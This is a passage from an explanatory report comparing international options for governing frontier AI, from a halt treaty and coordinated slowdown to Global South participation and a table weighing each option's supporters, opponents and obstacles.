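A treaty to halt frontier AI is the option least likely to happen. The United States and China would both have to stop their leading companies and trust each other to keep to the agreement. Companies would have to withdraw models that customers already depend on. The summit signatories define frontier AI as models with the potential for "severe or widespread harm", which leaves room for long arguments about what to halt.

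Some company chiefs want a milder measure, a coordinated slowdown. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to "pace the frontier" in this way, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). A slowdown would let companies keep selling their current models and would not require them to accept liability.

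### Who gets to write the rules?

Researchers in developing countries often ask about capacity and influence before they ask whether a rule should be binding. Narayanan and Danish argue that most people in the Global South feel the effects of AI but have almost no say in how it develops. Their example is data labellers, who work with AI every day but can't influence how it changes their jobs. They want future summits to set aside money for developing countries to take part. They also want the third UN Dialogue to meet in the Global South, because visas and travel keep people away from Geneva and New York.

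They also point to the $3 billion Global Fund for AI that Guterres proposed, which would help pay for skills, data and computing power. A country without these could ratify a treaty but be unable to check any AI models.

Research ICT Africa wants governments to change what they count as safety. It says international discussions often concentrate on frontier risks and leave out targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. It also wants developers and users held accountable from a system's design until after its release.

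Governments and civil society groups in the Global South hold different positions on slowing AI down. Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier development but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix reported. It worries that countries already ahead could use safety as a reason to keep others out. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian group, nevertheless endorsed the full moratorium. Two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, used their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) to ask the UN Dialogue for a Global South-led approach based on human rights and respect for the planet's limits.

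### The options compared

Governments could choose several of these options at once. A tracker and wider ratification could go ahead without the United States, but a moratorium or an inspectorate for frontier models could not achieve much without it.

| Option | Main supporters | Opposition | Human rights | Frontier risk | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tracker | Policy researchers | Little in public | Only if it covers older promises | Only if it covers older promises | No permanent staff; too many endorsers |
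| UN Dialogue and Panel | Most UN members | US warnings against global governance | Evidence and debate | Evidence and debate | No power to require anything |
| Risk Management Framework | Guterres | Probably the US | Indirect, through testing and transparency | Common testing and oversight | One-year deadline and a new Secretary-General |
| International institution | Call for Control states; about 400 scientists | The US; some experts doubt the need | Limited, mainly privacy and security | Standards, incident reports and possibly inspection | Access to American and Chinese models |
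| Framework Convention | The EU, its only ratifier so far | Little in public | Legal duties and remedies | General duties to assess risks | At least four more ratifications |
| Moratorium | More than 60 organisations and experts | The US, given its stance on regulation | Mandatory due diligence and liability | A halt until safeguards exist | US and Chinese consent, and enforcement |
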